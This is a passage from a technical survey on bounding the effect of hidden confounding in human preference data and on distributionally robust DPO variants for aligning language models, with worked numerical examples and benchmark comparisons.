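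Bayes' rule gives the same answer more directly. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses it to turn the odds ratio into a comparison between users who judged and users who did not. Each preference is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times as common among the users who did not judge as among those who did. The judges split 60% for A and 40% for B, so with $\Lambda=2$, at least 30% of the other users prefer A and at least 20% prefer B. A's share among them is therefore between 30% and 80%. They make up half of all users, so averaging with the judges' 60% gives an overall share of 45% to 70%.

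In this version, A's overall share falls to 50% if only 40% of the silent half prefer A. Then 60% of the silent half and 40% of the judges would prefer B, a ratio of 1.5. So the conclusion that most users prefer A first fails at $\Lambda=1.5$.

The conclusion is more fragile when fewer people judge the pair. Preference data normally include judgments from almost nobody on a given pair. In that case, the majority can fail at $\Lambda=1.25$, and the range at $\Lambda=2$ is 30% to 80%.

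### Why the average weight matters

Some estimators divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights but don't require that sum to equal the number of users. At $\Lambda=2$, A's share is then lowest when A's supporters get a weight of 1.5 and B's supporters get a weight of 3, which gives $900/(900+1200)=43\%$. Reversing the weights gives the highest share, $1800/(1800+600)=75\%$. Both scenarios are impossible, because the judges would represent 2,100 or 2,400 users when there are only 2,000.

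| $\Lambda$ | Range with the average weight fixed | Range with the average weight free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 56% to 63% | 56% to 64% |
| 1.5 | 50% to 67% | 50% to 69% |
| 2 | 45% to 70% | 43% to 75% |
| 5 | 36% to 76% | 23% to 88% |
| no limit | 30% to 80% | 0% to 100% |

The looser range still contains the truth, but it wastes information. At $\Lambda=5$ it is wider than the 30% to 80% range that holds without any assumption. The tighter range is sharp, meaning every value in it fits both the data and the cap, so only a further assumption or new data could narrow it.

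### What the cap leaves out

The marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly a hidden factor affects who judges, but not how strongly it affects their judgements. This can make even sharp bounds very wide. In the jargon example, experts were half of all users but wrote 90% of the technical prompts. If only a small fraction of users write any given prompt, being an expert multiplies the odds of judging it by 1.8 and being a novice multiplies them by 0.2, so the model holds only if $\Lambda$ is at least 5.

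At $\Lambda=5$, the recorded 73% preference for jargon is compatible with anything from 15% to 95% among all users. The true share was 45%, which the range includes once $\Lambda$ reaches about 2.04. The range at $\Lambda=5$ is wider because it allows for a hidden factor that affects participation as strongly as expertise does and also determines everyone's preference. Expertise doesn't fully determine preference, since 10% of novices like the jargon and 20% of experts don't.

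The cap also has to hold for everyone. If some kind of user never judges the pair, no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) cites an example from smoking research, in which peer pressure makes a few people almost certain to smoke. A cap large enough for them is far too large for everyone else. The paper instead lets a proportion of people exceed the cap, including people whose true chance is 0 or 1.

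Values of $\Lambda$ from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies may use different models. The older Rosenbaum model compares two people who look alike in the records, whereas the marginal model compares one person with the average. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) explains that a cap of $\sqrt\Lambda$ in the marginal model corresponds to a cap of $\Lambda$ in Rosenbaum's. For example, under a marginal cap of 2, the odds of treatment for two people who look alike in the records can differ by a factor of 4.

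### Confounding-robust policy improvement

In a well-known medical case, confounded data made a harmful treatment look beneficial. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes how an observational study by the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the therapy early because heart disease had become dangerously common among the women taking it.

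Kallus and Zhou's method departs from a baseline policy, such as current medical practice, only where the evidence survives a plausible amount of confounding. Each patient $i$ has recorded characteristics $X_i$, a treatment $T_i$ equal to 1 or −1, and a loss $Y_i$, where lower is better. The new policy treats the patient with probability $\pi(X_i)$ and the baseline with probability $\pi_0(X_i)$. For given weights $W_i$, the estimated regret of the new policy against the baseline is

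$$\hat R(\pi;W)=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,r_i}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad r_i=2\,\big(\pi(X_i)-\pi_0(X_i)\big)\,T_i\,Y_i.$$

A patient for whom the two policies agree contributes nothing. Where the new policy treats more often, the losses of treated patients count against it and those of untreated patients count in its favour. The factor of 2 appears because the true weights average 2 when there are two treatments. The weights have the same limits as before, with $e$ now the recorded chance of the treatment that the patient received. (Kallus and Zhou write $\Gamma$ for $\Lambda$.)

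The method chooses the policy whose regret is lowest under the worst permitted weights. If the worst-case regret is $\lambda$, increasing a patient's weight raises the average when $r_i$ is above $\lambda$ and lowers it when $r_i$ is below. The worst case therefore gives every patient above some cutoff the maximum weight and everyone else the minimum, so the algorithm can find these weights by sorting the patients by $r_i$ and searching for the cutoff. It then adjusts the policy slightly to lower the regret under those weights, finds the new worst weights and repeats. Because a step can make the result worse, the algorithm keeps the best policy found so far.

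Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, every policy in the class has a true regret no higher than its estimated worst-case regret plus a sampling error. For the policy classes they consider, this error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The baseline has zero regret against itself under any weights, so if the class includes it, the lowest worst-case regret is at most zero. The chosen policy therefore does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. It does better if its worst-case regret is below zero by more than that error.

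This guarantee requires bounded losses, true treatment probabilities above a positive minimum, and an uncertainty set that contains the true weights. The last condition is the hardest to justify because the data can't confirm that $\Lambda$ is large enough. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that even the existence of a finite $\Lambda$ is untestable.

They first tested the method on simulated patients, only some of whom benefited from treatment. The hidden variable was whether a patient benefited, and it changed the odds of treatment by a factor of up to $\Lambda\approx4.5$. Policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better, with the largest improvement when $\Lambda$ was set near its true value. When $\Lambda$ was set very high, the robust policies almost always withheld treatment.

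Kallus and Zhou also used 7,233 cases from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin alone with aspirin plus a high dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Adding heparin raised a combined measure of bad outcomes by 0.13. To make heparin look better than it was, they deleted the tenth of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the tenth of aspirin-only patients with the best, then trained policies on about 2,430 patients at a time. The robust policy did about as well as one that ignored confounding when $\Lambda$ was near 1, and improved at higher values. For $\Lambda$ between about 1.35 and 1.65, it gave between 1% and 20% of patients more than a 40% chance of receiving heparin, and these patients had a higher predicted risk of death. Above about 2.5, it gave heparin to almost nobody.

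These results are encouraging, but they don't test the guarantee. A heparin patient with one of the worst outcomes had no chance of staying in the data, so no finite $\Lambda$ describes the deletion.

Kallus and Zhou also tried a less cautious uncertainty set that limits the total change in the weights as well as each individual change. This suits cases where confounding affects only some people. The less cautious set matched or beat the ordinary set in the simulation but did worse on the stroke data.

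### Sharp bounds and better estimates

The 2018 method leaves the average weight free, so its bounds are looser. According to Jin and colleagues, the 2021 journal version fixes the average over the whole dataset. Weight can still shift in the worst case between people with different recorded characteristics. For example, the 1,000 judges of one prompt could stand for 2,200 users, 200 too many, if the judges of another prompt stood for 200 too few. Sharp bounds require the right average within each recorded context.

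Jin and colleagues and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) both use a worst-case formula that meets this requirement. If a fraction $k$ of judges have the maximum weight and the rest have the minimum, the average weight is right only when $k=1/(1+\Lambda)$, whatever the recorded chance $e$. At $\Lambda=2$, one third of the judges in the 60% example have a weight of 3 and the others have 1.5. A's share is lowest when that third are all B's supporters. About 333 of B's 400 supporters then have a weight of 3 and the other 67 have 1.5, which gives the average of 2.75 found earlier.

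To estimate a sharp bound, a developer therefore needs the recorded chance of each treatment, the outcome level that separates the two groups, and the average outcome on each side of it. The developer does not need to search over weights. Both papers add correction terms, much like those in doubly robust estimation, so that small errors in these quantities have no first-order effect on the result. Jin and colleagues can use estimates whose errors shrink only slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which many machine-learning methods can achieve. They explain that the older method needs $n^{-1/2}$, which in practice requires a correctly specified model of who gets which treatment. Hess and colleagues prove that their estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

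Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with two treatments. The table gives regret against a policy that assigns treatment at random, so lower values are better. Both robust methods received the true $\Lambda$.

| True $\Lambda$ | Doubly robust, ignoring confounding | Kallus and Zhou's method | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.71 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
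| 8 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| 16 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

With weak confounding, robustness did more harm than good. From $\Lambda=4$ upward, the sharp method did clearly better. The older method did poorly partly because it has a different goal. It returns to the baseline when it can't rule out harm, and this table doesn't measure the benefit of doing so.

Hess and colleagues also used the stroke trial, this time with four treatments. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method gave the best policy overall, at $\Lambda=24$. But if the four treatments were equally common, the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about 3.1. The value of $\Lambda$ that gives the best policy can therefore be a poor guide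 to the strength of the confounding.

Hess and colleagues call maximising a policy's worst-case value equivalent to maximising its worst-case improvement over a baseline, but Jin and colleagues show that the two goals can lead to different policies. Suppose treatment succeeds between 45% and 70% of the time, and no treatment, the baseline, succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. Maximising the worst-case value favours treatment, because 45% is more than 40%. Maximising the worst-case improvement keeps the baseline, because treatment could do 15 percentage points worse (45% against 60%). The two goals agree when the baseline's value is known exactly.

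Jin and colleagues applied both goals to data on 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme, and the difference was large. The best policy that ignored confounding assigned training to nearly everyone. From $\Lambda=1.5$, the policy with the best worst-case improvement over no training assigned it to almost nobody. The policy with the best worst-case value still assigned training at $\Lambda=2$ to people who had at least 10.5 years of education and had earned less than $35,144, but from $\Lambda=2.5$ it assigned it to only about 4.6% of applicants. Jin and colleagues' calibration suggested $\Lambda=2.5$ for the improvement goal and 4.5 for the value goal, and at those values both policies assigned very little training.

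A further option let applicants decide for themselves, as they had in the original data. Its average result is known because the data record it directly. At $\Lambda=1.5$, the policy with the best worst-case value chose this option for 98.5% of applicants.

With more than two treatments, the bound on a policy's value is still valid but may not be sharp. Hess and colleagues present it as sharp for any number of treatments. Jin and colleagues prove this for two and leave the general case open, because a single hidden factor might not produce the worst case for every treatment at once.

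### Decisions that follow one another

The effect of confounding is harder to bound when one choice leads to another, as in a conversation, because the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If every step has a recorded chance of one half and $\Lambda=2$, the largest possible weight for a single step is twice the smallest, so over ten steps the ratio can reach $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Fixing the average weights rules out some of these combinations, but uncertainty can still grow quickly.

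A developer also has to defend more assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* uses a separate $\Lambda$ for each of two time points, and the second applies to people with the same earlier treatment and recorded history. That history may already reflect the hidden factor. In PRISM, for example, an unrecorded taste could affect a participant's first rating, the later pairs and the judgements of those pairs.

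Frauen and colleagues list confounding that changes over time among the open problems in evaluating AI agents. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) try to recover the true effects instead of bounding them. They combine several datasets and use instrumental variables and proxies (recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor). Their method replaces the cap on confounding with other strong assumptions. One is completeness, which means roughly that the proxies vary enough to reveal every relevant difference in the hidden factor.

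### What language models would require

Frauen and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis of preference data as a research opportunity. As of December 2026, no paper appears to have applied the marginal sensitivity model to preference training for language models, so the 60% example is an illustration, not an established method.

To apply it, a developer would first have to define the treatment. Frauen and colleagues' choice, the pair of answers, leads naturally to a bound on a policy's win rate. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 20% of the time and B otherwise, and a new policy gives A with probability $p$. If a share $s$ of users prefer A, the new policy's win rate against the reference is

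$$\frac12+(p-0.2)\Big(s-\frac12\Big).$$

At $\Lambda=2$, $s$ lies between 45% and 70%, so a policy that always gives A wins between 46% and 66% of the time against the reference policy. Any $p$ above 0.2 loses on average if $s$ is 45%, and any $p$ below 0.2 loses if $s$ is 70%, so keeping the reference policy minimises worst-case regret against it. At $\Lambda=1.2$, $s$ is at least 56%, and always giving A wins at least 54.8% of the time. The reference policy wins half the time against itself whatever $s$ is, so optimising worst-case value and optimising worst-case improvement lead to the same policy here. At $\Lambda=2$, using either criterion means giving up a possible gain of 16 points to avoid a possible loss of 4, which not every developer would want.

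Real answers are much harder to handle than A and B because a developer needs the probability that each pair entered the data. If a known model wrote the answers, the developer can at least calculate its probability of writing them. But if each token in a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer had a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, and weights based on numbers this small are useless in practice. Most answers also occur only once, so there is no group of judges to average over.

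Jin and colleagues' results require the recorded chance of every treatment to stay above a fixed minimum, a requirement that free text violates. Frauen and colleagues raise the related problem that many texts appear in only a narrow range of contexts. Hess and colleagues found that their estimator stayed stable as they added treatments, while Kallus and Zhou's method fell back to its baseline. Their experiments used a fixed list of treatments, though, and a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible answers.

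A developer could get around this by sorting answers into a few types, such as jargon-heavy and plain. They could then estimate how often each type occurs and bound the share of users who prefer it. However, the bound would apply only to the mix of answers in the log, so it would not cover a policy that learned to write a different kind of jargon-heavy answer.

The meaning of $\Lambda$ would depend on whom the developer wants to serve. If the target is the people who send a given prompt, and each of them judges a randomly chosen pair, $\Lambda=1$ by design. If the target is all users, $\Lambda$ must also cover the hidden reasons why some people send that prompt and others don't. In the jargon example, including these reasons raises $\Lambda$ to 5.

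Converting a bound on preference shares into a bound on reward also requires assumptions. If everyone shares one reward function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, a share between 45% and 70% implies a reward gap between −0.20 and 0.85. If people's rewards differ, a developer needs both a value for $\Lambda$ and a limit on how strong anyone's preference can be.

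## Robustness to shifted or unreliable preference data

The marginal sensitivity model limits one cause of error, the link between hidden characteristics and who judges. Distributionally robust optimisation makes no assumption about the cause. It chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within some distance of the recorded data. Several research groups have trained language models this way.

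Let $z$ be one comparison, $\ell_\theta(z)$ its DPO loss under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $P_0$ the distribution that produced the data. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions and $\rho$ is the radius of the uncertainty set. Researchers usually describe the inner maximisation as the move of an adversary, an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and picks the least favourable distribution in the set.

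If the distribution the developer cares about is in the set, the policy's loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss. The reference policy has a DPO loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$ on every comparison, whatever the label, because its implicit reward is zero for every answer. So if the policy class includes the reference, the robust optimum has a loss of at most $\log 2$ on every distribution in the set. There is no guarantee for distributions outside it. Kallus and Zhou's method has a similar guarantee of doing no worse than a baseline, but theirs concerns the outcome itself. A lower DPO loss can come with a lower true reward, as in Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example.

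The methods below differ in what the adversary may change. The jargon example is a useful test of each method. The mostly expert judges preferred the jargon-heavy answer 73% of the time, but only 45% of all users prefer it. A method covers this confounding only if the adversary can choose a distribution in which the jargon-heavy answer is preferred 45% of the time.

### The whole data distribution

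In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the adversary change prompts, answers and labels together. They want a model trained on one population's preferences to work acceptably for another, and measure the shift in two ways.

One is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, applied here to distributions of comparisons instead of policies. It is infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to a comparison that has zero probability under $P_0$. When $P_0$ is the empirical distribution of the log, the adversary can therefore make recorded comparisons more or less common but can't add new ones.

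The other is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability:

$$W_p(P,P_0)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $d(z,z')$ is the distance between two comparisons, and $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability from $P_0$ to $P$. For example, moving a tenth of the probability by a distance of 2 gives $W_1=0.2$. The adversary can now create comparisons that nobody recorded, such as one with a slightly reworded answer. How much this increases $W_1$ depends on how the developer defines $d$.

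Using these distances in the robust problem gives two losses, KLDPO and Wasserstein DPO (WDPO). Solving either problem exactly is too expensive for a language model, so Xu and colleagues use approximations. For KLDPO, setting the derivative of the adversary's problem to zero shows that the worst case gives recorded comparison $i$ a weight

$$P_i\;\propto\;e^{\ell_\theta(z_i)/\tau}.$$

The training algorithm computes these weights and minimises the weighted loss. A smaller temperature $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius. At $\tau=0.005$, which Xu and colleagues used for a 3-billion-parameter model, increasing a comparison's loss by 0.01 multiplies its weight by $e^2\approx7.4$.

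WDPO adds a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_\theta(z_i)+\rho_o\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell_\theta(z_i)\big\|^2}.$$

The penalty uses the gradient with respect to the data, so it is large when a small change to a comparison would greatly change the loss on that comparison. The approximation comes from a theorem about $W_2$ sets whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. In practice, Xu and colleagues treat $\rho_o$ as a tuning parameter.

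Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated policy parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Their theorem bounds the *squared* error by a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, and taking the square root gives the reported rate. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for ordinary DPO. Both rates are upper bounds, and the paper leaves open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate for robust DPO.

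The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires enough variety in the compared answers under every distribution in the set. This limits the set's radius, because a large enough set includes distributions concentrated on a single pair. The estimates converge to the best policy for a set centred on the distribution that produced the logged data, so more data won't correct confounding in that distribution.

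Xu and colleagues tested a preference shift most directly by training GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changing the evaluation to reward anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training labels but deteriorated sharply as the evaluation shifted towards anger, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable. In another test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on equal mixtures of two reward objectives. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, three of which measured objectives absent from training.

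They also tested larger Llama models on six standard benchmarks. The table gives three of these scores and the average of all six.

| Model | Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep soft reasoning | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3B | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3B | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
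| 8B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

KLDPO's gains are large, but these benchmarks mostly measure ability, not whether a model suits people with different preferences. The 8B model scored 3% in mathematics after DPO, which suggests that DPO had damaged it. Part of KLDPO's lead may therefore come from doing less damage, but this is hard to judge because the main results omit the models' scores before training.

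A KL set can represent the jargon error because the log contains labels in both directions, and the adversary can make labels favouring the plain answer more common. If the log has many labels for this pair and the policy can fit any reward gap, KLDPO multiplies the recorded log-odds by $\tau/(1+\tau)$. At $\tau=1$, it treats the recorded 73% as 62%. The result never falls below 50%, however small $\tau$ is.

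The weights also don't show whether a label comes from an under-represented group or is a mistake. A novice's honest label and an expert's misclick both have a high loss under a policy that favours jargon, so both get more weight.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, mainly to protect against a change in prompts. In a batch of ten comparisons with $\rho=0.2$, the adversary removes the two with the lowest loss and raises the weight of the one with the highest from 0.1 to 0.3. The paper applies this method to reward models, PPO and DPO.

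Their reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at $\rho=0.2$, a gain about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. With larger sets, the average dropped to 61.0% at $\rho=0.4$ and 46.4% at $\rho=1$. Robust PPO gave small and uneven gains.

Robust DPO raised accuracy on MT-Bench, which was not in the training data, from 61.1% to 64.4% at $\rho=0.4$. But it also raised accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, from 60.9% to 64.5% at $\rho=1$, so the benefit does not seem specific to shifted data.

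When Mandal and colleagues optimise a policy against a fixed reward model, the adversary can change only the distribution of prompts. It can make technical prompts more common, but the reward model still gives jargon the same advantage on each of them. The uncertainty set therefore does not cover the jargon error at any radius.

### The label probability of each pair

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier method based on the assumption that only a few labels are badly wrong. It gives every comparison an adjustable offset to its reward gap and penalises the total size of the offsets, so most stay at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the fitted reward, the offset absorbs part of the loss, which limits that label's influence. KLDPO instead gives such labels more weight. R3M suits occasional misclicks. In the jargon example, though, the labels most likely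 to look like errors are the 27% that favour the plain answer, and discounting them would make the bias worse.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers usually control the prompts and answers, so only the labels need protection. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the recorded share $q$ of judges who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The adversary may replace it with any $p$ that satisfies

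$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions. Write $\ell_1$ for the loss when the label favours $y_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the loss when it favours $y_2$. The expected loss, $p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_2$, is a straight line in $p$, so its maximum is at one end of the permitted range:

$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The plus sign applies when the policy favours $y_2$ and the minus sign when it favours $y_1$. With $q=0.60$ and $\rho=0.04$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.04\times0.24}\approx0.098$, so the adversary moves the share to 0.698 or 0.502. The calculation is exact and adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

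Let $m=h_\pi(y_1)-h_\pi(y_2)$ be the policy's implicit reward gap. The expected loss is $\log(1+e^m)-p\,m$, so the adversary sets $p$ to the lower end of its range if $m$ is positive and to the upper end if $m$ is negative. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately therefore matches whichever end is closer to 50%. If the range includes 50%, the best gap is zero, which leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged. At $\rho=0.04$, a recorded preference of 60% produces a gap of 0.008 instead of 0.41, so it has almost no effect on training.

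Robust training of this kind can weaken or cancel a recorded preference, but it can't reverse one. At $\rho=0.1$, the largest radius Kim and colleagues tested, the range for the jargon-heavy answer is 59% to 87%. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the jargon-heavy answer 67% of the time. This is better than ordinary DPO's 88%, but still well above the 40% that labels from randomly assigned judges would have led to. From $\rho\approx0.27$ upward, the policy stays at 50%.

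DPO-PRO also needs an estimate of $q$ for each pair. If a pair has only one label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a point and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest taking $q$ from repeated labels, an AI judge or a reward model. Otherwise, a developer can replace 1 with a slightly smaller number, which assumes the same uncertainty for every pair.

The range is also narrow when the judges nearly all agree. If only experts judged a pair and nearly all agreed, the method would treat the label as reliable, even if most novices would have disagreed.

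Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with a model of about 3 billion parameters. They used a reward model to supply the true preference shares, then mixed in flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the same reward model rated the trained policy's answer above the dataset's chosen answer.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
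|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

They write that DPO-PRO did better at every noise level on this measure, but both baselines beat it when 30% of labels were flipped. Its clearest robustness gain came when 60% were flipped, so that most labels favoured the wrong response. At that level, a response that is truly preferred 90% of the time is recorded as preferred only 42% of the time. Learning less from such labels helps, which fits the calculation above.

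In a second task, models wrote reward functions for a public health programme in which health workers call mothers. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with 30% of labels flipped. Noise should not help this much, so the measurement is probably unstable.

### Labels collected during training

In online training, the current policy writes the pairs that people or a reward model then label. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let each pair's preference share move by up to $\rho$ in either direction. For a binary label this is a Wasserstein ball, and the straight-line argument again gives an exact penalty:

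$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}}+\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big|h_\pi(y_1)-h_\pi(y_2)\big|.$$

A policy can lower this penalty by staying close to the reference or, because it writes the pairs itself, by giving nearly the same answer every time. In a two-answer example from Li and colleagues, the expected gap is 0.39 when the policy has raised the log-odds of one answer by 1, but 0.0009 when it has raised them by 10, because the two sampled answers are then almost always identical. The penalty therefore doesn't reliably limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

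For log-linear policies with a finite list of answers, Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the policy barely improve the objective. The policy at that point may not be the best one. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$.

Their experiment closely resembles the problem of hidden bias in the judges. Each prompt had 12 candidate answers, and the recorded preferences leaned towards a redundant style whenever that style conflicted with the true reward. The bias moved preference shares by at most 0.075. The robust method used 0.075 as its radius, so its uncertainty set contained the true preferences.

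| Method | Loss on true preferences | Worst-case loss | Average reward gap, divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust training | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

Robust training lowered the worst-case loss but had a higher loss on the true preferences than ordinary training. The value 0.6931 is $\log 2$, the loss of the reference policy, so the robust policy had apparently learned almost nothing. A well-tuned KL penalty did about as well. Among the radii Li and colleagues tried, the largest that kept the true reward within 0.001 of ordinary training was 40 times smaller.

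### Ranked lists

Some datasets rank several answers to each prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to its $e^{r}$.

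The adversary may move a probability of up to $\rho$ from the recorded ranking $s$ to any other ranking $s'$ of the same answers. The robust loss is then

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(s)+\rho\max_{s'}\ell(s').$$

The worst of the $K!$ possible rankings of $K$ answers puts them in reverse order of their current scores. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only the set of answers from which people choose at the second neighbour's turn. If the higher-scoring answer comes second, it remains in that set and makes every choice from it less probable, so the loss is higher. Repeating such swaps leads to the reverse order, which a computer can find by sorting.

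For a pair of answers with many labels, this set allows the recorded share $q$ to fall as low as $(1-\rho)q$ or rise as high as $(1-\rho)q+\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$, the jargon share can fall from 73% to 66%. The set can represent a limited number of missing judges with different tastes, whatever the reason they are missing, but the limit is the same for every list.

Wu and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback's lists of four answers. One kind of error swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, and another moved a lower-ranked answer to the top. The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter model's ranking agreed with clean held-out rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no association. The columns for Mandal and colleagues' method and KLDPO come from Wu and colleagues' own versions of them.

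| Errors in training rankings | DPO | Mandal | KLDPO | Ordinary list loss | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close neighbours, 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Wrong top answer, 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top answer, all lists | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

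Most of the improvement over DPO comes from using the whole ranking. Adding robustness with $\rho=0.05$ helps a little when some labels are wrong and more when every top answer is wrong, but $\rho=0.10$ does worse than the ordinary list loss in every row. Both methods that reweight whole comparisons do worse than DPO when the top answer is wrong, as one would expect if they give wrong labels extra weight for their high loss.

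Online results with a reward model as the judge were also sensitive to the radius $\rho$. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 23.8% of the time without robustness, 24.2% at $\rho=0.02$, 28.9% at $\rho=0.05$ and 25.8% at $\rho=0.10$.

### The reward function

A developer can also leave the data alone and let the adversary change the learned reward. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each answer an interval $\hat r(y)\pm\kappa(y)$ around its estimated reward. The worst case for any policy puts every reward at the bottom of its interval, so the robust optimum is

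$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\hat r(y)-\kappa(y))/\beta}.$$

This is the ordinary optimum with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled, so a developer can apply it without retraining.

The width $\kappa$ comes from a graph in which each answer is a point and each line between two answers has a weight $N_{ij}$, the number of times people compared them. The graph Laplacian is the matrix $L$ for which

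$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

for any list of rewards $v$. It measures how strongly the comparisons constrain differences in reward. Ahmed and colleagues set $\kappa(y)$ proportional to the square root of answer $y$'s diagonal entry in $L^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $L$. If people compared A with B 90 times and B with C 10 times, the interval for C is about 1.7 times as wide as the interval for A.

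The intervals provably contain the true rewards with high probability if everyone shares one reward function, the Bradley–Terry model holds, rewards are bounded and the comparisons connect all the answers. Free-text data rarely meet the last condition, because most answers appear in only one comparison.

The intervals account only for sampling error, so a confounded pair that is compared often would look especially safe. With 100 times as many comparisons of each pair, the intervals are a tenth as wide. In the jargon example, they would narrow around a reward gap of 0.99 and soon exclude the gap of −0.20 that labels from randomly assigned judges would give.

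In a simulated grid with safe and risky actions, the robust policy earned a 6.9% higher return than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The language-model test on HH-RLHF is much weaker evidence. It used a score for how ambiguous each prompt was instead of the graph, and accuracy stayed at 58%. If that score is the same for every answer to a prompt, as the description suggests, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the policy does not change.

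Wang and colleagues also treat the reward as uncertain, but they use a Wasserstein set and minimise regret.

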